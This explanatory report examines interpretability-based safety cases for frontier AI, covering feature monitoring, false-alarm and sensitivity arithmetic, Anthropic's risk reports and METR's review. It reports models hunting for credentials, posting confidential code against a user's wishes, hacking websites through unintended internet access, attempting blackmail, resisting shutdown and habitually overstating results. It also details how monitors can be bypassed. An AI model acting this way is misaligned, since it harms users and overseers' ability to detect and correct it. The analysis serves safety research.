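*Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components*, by Roger Grosse of Anthropic, describes hypothetical arguments for releasing a model at AI Safety Level 4, a tier in Anthropic's policy at the time for models that could cause catastrophic harm. One sketch relies mainly on internal evidence from interpretability, one on controlling a model that might be hostile, and one on the incentives that training creates. None of them is official policy, and Grosse wrote that none fully deals with the risk of sabotage.

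The interpretability sketch works roughly as follows:

1. Researchers split the model's activations into features, using dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes sparse autoencoders.
2. They look for *features of high concern*, such as an intention to carry out a harmful plan. One way is to see which features become active when they instruct the model to misbehave, or alter its activations so that it does.
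3. They monitor those features whenever anyone uses the model, inside or outside the company.
4. If the features become active more than a handful of times, the company withdraws the model and goes back to a weaker one.

The rollback condition commits the company to act on what it finds, which few safety arguments do. It also requires very accurate features. Suppose the company monitors a billion conversations and rolls back after more than five alarms. A feature that fires by mistake in one conversation in a million would cause about a thousand alarms, so the false-alarm rate has to be about one in 200 million or lower. Raising the alarm threshold can lower the rate, but the monitor then misses more real cases. When false alarms are that rare, the absence of an alarm multiplies the odds of a harmful plan by almost exactly 1 − s, where s is the readout sensitivity. The scheme is therefore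 of little use unless s stays high under a very strict threshold.

Interpretability researcher Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill asked how anyone would find these features to begin with. Dictionary learning generally finds only features that are active somewhere in the data. A feature of high concern must almost never be active in harmless use, or the company would have to withdraw the model. So researchers have to look elsewhere, and he suggested several places:

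- the base model, before safety training
- transcripts of harmful behaviour that the model didn't write
- the model's responses when told to behave badly
- the model's activations after researchers have altered them to cause bad behaviour

All of these assume that the features will transfer to a model that misbehaves on its own. Telling the model to misbehave is also difficult because a model fit for release should refuse to take catastrophic actions even when instructed to. Goldowsky-Dill thought researchers could show that transfer was likely but would struggle to become highly confident of it. If transfer fails, the result is a bypass. For example, the monitored feature might belong to a mechanism for obeying instructions to sabotage code, which a model that chose sabotage by itself would not need.

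He was more hopeful about features that are worrying only in some contexts. A model can lie harmlessly when it plays a shady car salesman, so researchers could find a deception feature there and test whether it is also active when the model vouches for code with a hidden backdoor. That test requires realistic model organisms. Models trained on poisoned data seem feasible to build, but realistic schemers are much harder, and waiting to catch a real one would be risky.

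Grosse replied that finding such features was indeed an open problem and might prove impossible. He suggested that a combination of features might work even if no single feature does. For instance, the monitor could raise an alarm only if a feature for harmful intent is active and features for attributing the thought to a fictional character are not. This would prevent many false alarms from novels and role-play, but it could also make the monitor miss real cases, because a model can mistake a real situation for fiction. In the blackmail experiment described earlier, "fictional" appeared in the readout while the model was still reading the emails. If a model attempted blackmail in that state, a monitor that excluded fiction might fail to raise an alarm.

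### Testing the developer's understanding

Evan Hubinger of Anthropic has proposed evaluations that test how well a developer understands its model, in addition to how the model behaves. A developer that couldn't explain its model's behaviour would fail, even if the model passed every behavioural test.

Hubinger argued that the standard must address the worst case and not depend on one narrow set of inputs. Otherwise, a developer could pass with a good average that hides rare failures, as can happen with causal scrubbing. He thought scrubbing over the whole training distribution would help, but doubted it would solve the problem.

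Hubinger's standard suits claims that a behaviour never occurs, because those are claims about the worst case. But no existing method can meet the standard for a production model. The worst-case proofs described earlier cover transformers with about 8,300 weights. The standard would have blocked every frontier model released so far if applied strictly. A looser version would require someone to decide how thorough the search for the worst case must be.

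### From sketches to published cases

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), the company's first safety case about misalignment in its deployed models, concluded that the risk of misaligned actions contributing to a catastrophe was very low but not fully negligible. Hubinger and a colleague reviewed the report internally, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed it externally. Both reviews accepted the level of risk but questioned some of the argument and evidence. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Bowman (2025) describes six months of work that drew on information from hundreds of people, and says that real deployments exposed constraints that hypothetical exercises had missed.

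Internal evidence has had a supporting role in the cases since then. Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 included "exploratory interpretability investigations" in its argument that the model could not undermine the alignment assessment. That part of the argument also covered the model's limited reliability on complex tasks, its awareness of being tested and the faithfulness of its written reasoning.

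Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on Claude Mythos Preview, rated the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". Anthropic argues that the model is unlikely to attempt serious harm, and that monitoring and security would probably stop it if it did. Anthropic uses interpretability evidence when it considers whether a model could hide its goals so well that nobody notices for months after release. It thinks this is very unlikely for Opus 4.6 and weaker models, mainly because they lack the ability to hide their goals that well, and says a "limited amount" of internal investigation provides further reassurance.

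*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on the Mythos Preview system card, reports that Mythos Preview sometimes searched the memory of running programs for credentials and once posted confidential code publicly against the user's wishes. Internal features associated with concealment and strategic manipulation were active during such episodes. This suggests that the model represented these concepts as it acted, but not that they caused the actions.

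Anthropic's researchers had chosen these episodes by the model's behaviour, so they could calculate the readout's sensitivity if they also counted any episodes in which the features did not activate.

| Internal evidence | What it supports | How far it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Concealment features during Mythos Preview's rule-breaking | The concepts were present | Episodes that people had already found |
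| More blackmail by Sonnet 4.5 after removal of "fake", "fictional" and similar concepts | The behaviour depends partly on the concepts | 180 runs of one scenario in six versions |
| Investigations in the Opus 4.6 report | Hidden misalignment is absent | "Exploratory" |
| Investigations cited in the April update | Hidden misalignment is absent | "Limited" |

Evidence of coverage matters most for claims that something is absent. Anthropic candidly calls these investigations "exploratory" and "limited", which reflects how little weight it puts on them. An assessor who wanted to rely on them more would need measurements of their coverage.

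### The argument of August 2026

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes a more formal argument. Anthropic now defines misalignment as a property of a particular computation, whether or not anyone can observe it. A model that schemes within a single pass through its layers counts as misaligned even if its answer looks harmless. Commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes this definition in *Anthropic Risk Report* and largely approves of it. Although the definition concerns what happens inside the model, none of the eight main claims in Anthropic's report is about a specific internal mechanism.

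For each kind of misalignment, Anthropic breaks down the risk as

risk = (probability that it occurs) × (expected harm if it occurs) × (share of the harm not mitigated)

It then argues that at least one factor is low for each kind of misalignment: *pervasive*, which appears across a wide range of inputs, and *context-dependent*, which appears only on some.

| Kind of misalignment | Probability | Expected harm | Share not mitigated |
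|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, since Anthropic has seen examples | Low | Low |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very low | No claim | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Low, combined with expected harm | Low, combined with probability | Low |

Much of this depends on Claim 1, that models are unlikely to have strong *covert capabilities*, the ability to deliberately undermine the methods people use to oversee them. If they had this ability, a lack of observed misbehaviour would be much weaker evidence. Anthropic's evidence for Claim 1 is that models are poor at reasoning without writing it down, at leaving things out of their written reasoning, at disguising their actions and at choosing when to act. Anthropic acknowledges that models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, and that many of the other claims would then fail too.

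Claim 1 is a reasonable answer to one kind of bypass, in which the model silently works out a complicated scheme. But a bypass could also be a habit, which requires no scheme. If training had rewarded a model thousands of times for overstating its results, the model might do so as automatically as it breaks lines at the right column.

Anthropic has other evidence for that case. In the April update, it says it would expect misbehaviour that training directly rewards to leave signs in the training data or the design of the training tasks. Such evidence complements internal monitoring, because the more practice a behaviour needs before it becomes automatic, the more rewarded examples there should be to find. However, Anthropic had not measured how well its check of the training tasks worked. Anthropic found and fixed numerous flawed tasks through the check, but the check missed others, and Anthropic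 trained on some of those.

Systematic misses also weaken the argument that people would catch a misaligned model in time. Anthropic reasons that such a model would probably make many attempts, many of them where monitors can see, and that the monitors would then detect at least one. The tool in the earlier example has an overall sensitivity of 57% because 40% of deceptive cases bypass the mechanism it examines. If each of ten attempts had an independent 43% chance of going unnoticed, the chance of missing all ten would be about 0.02%. But if a model that bypasses the mechanism once does so every time, that chance is about 40%. Anthropic's monitoring relies heavily on transcripts rather than activations, but the same reasoning applies to anything that transcript monitors consistently miss.

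Mowshowitz agrees that models probably lack strong covert capabilities for now, and thinks internal evidence gives some reassurance about their awareness of being tested. He is less sure that Anthropic would notice a problem. He points to an evaluation in which its models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic found out only when events at OpenAI prompted a retrospective review. He also notes that Anthropic's claims together imply a very low risk, and that the company settled on "low" to allow for uncertainty.

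### METR's review

In October, METR published its own assessment of the misalignment argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July 2026, based mainly on the limits of the models' capabilities and less on safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

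Their doubt about whether they would detect a higher risk is the readout-sensitivity problem applied to a whole risk assessment. A "low" rating is weak evidence of low risk if the same methods would also rate a moderate risk as "low".

The review was fairly lightweight. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, whereas METR (2026) also received other materials for its review of the Opus 4.6 report in March. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the October review but made no redactions.

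An argument from limited capabilities doesn't depend on the exclusivity premise, because a model that can't carry out a catastrophic plan can't do it by any route. But the argument gets weaker as models become more capable. Anthropic wrote in April that errors in its own training, monitoring, evaluation and security reflected a standard of rigour that would be insufficient for more capable models. Safety cases for those models will have to rely more on evidence about what they are disposed to do, and on safeguards that work even if that evidence is wrong.

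### How much weight internal evidence can bear

People who work on interpretability disagree about how much a safety case could rely on internal evidence. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared the field's goal to a highly precise MRI scan that would fully reveal a model's inner workings. Such a scan would leave no unexamined part of the model for a bypass to use, so internal evidence could be the main support for a safety case. Amodei describes this as a goal that has a real chance of success but has not yet been reached.

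Neel Nanda, who led the replication on Qwen, once hoped for something similar but no longer expected it by July 2025, when he spoke to podcast host Robert Wiblin. He now favours layers of imperfect safeguards that cover one another's gaps. As Wiblin summarised this view, detecting 90% of the concepts a model is using 90% of the time would be a real help. Wiblin also raised the problem of bypasses, suggesting that deception could be in the 10%, or even the 1%, that nobody understands. Nanda doesn't think any safety method can give full confidence, but argues that finding deceptive models with moderate reliability would still be extremely useful.

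In Nanda's example of overconfidence, researchers edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model also gave train directions to Rome, which suggested that the edit had replaced the stored fact. But an edit can have the same effect by a second route, adding a stronger record and leaving the old one in place. In later work, an edited model could answer "Rome" when a prompt mentioned the tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born. Nanda thinks many attempts to make models forget dangerous knowledge similarly suppress it without removing it. If a developer released such a model's weights believing the knowledge was gone, others could undo the suppression.

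Layers of safeguards help most when they miss different things. If two monitors each miss 30% of deceptive cases and their misses are independent, 9% of cases get past both. But if 20% of cases are habits that neither monitor can detect, and their other misses are independent, about 21% get past both. The J-lens and a monitor that reads written reasoning could easily miss the same cases in this way, because both detect content that the model can put into words. Checks on training data complement either one better.

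A more cautious approach is to use internal evidence to generate hypotheses, then confirm them by other means. Nanda's team investigated a model that seemed to resist being shut down. They read its written reasoning and suspected that it was only trying to finish its task. When they told it that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing, the resistance disappeared. Their hypothesis came from the model's text, but an activation readout could also have suggested it. Their conclusion was based on the change in behaviour, so it didn't depend on the text being a complete account of the model's thinking.

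The published evidence supports using interpretability tools to generate hypotheses and as one layer of monitoring. It does not yet support relying mainly on them to claim that a model is free of a given misbehaviour, because nobody has measured how often they miss naturally arising misbehaviour in a production model. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial understanding among the risks of interpretability.

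### What policies and laws require

In an early version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic suggested that assurance at AI Safety Level 4 might depend on solving open research problems, such as using interpretability to show that a model is unlikely to behave catastrophically. Version 3 moved away from the levels and towards published analysis and argument, including the risk reports. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays the criticism that this version also dropped unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if the company can't provide enough assurance. Amodei defends the changes as necessary for flexibility.

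California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but it largely lets them choose what evidence of safety to offer. No law or technical standard in force at the end of 2026 appears to require developers to report either readout sensitivity or how much of a model's inputs and internal routes their tests have reached. Outside reviewers can ask for those figures but depend on the access the developer agrees to give them.
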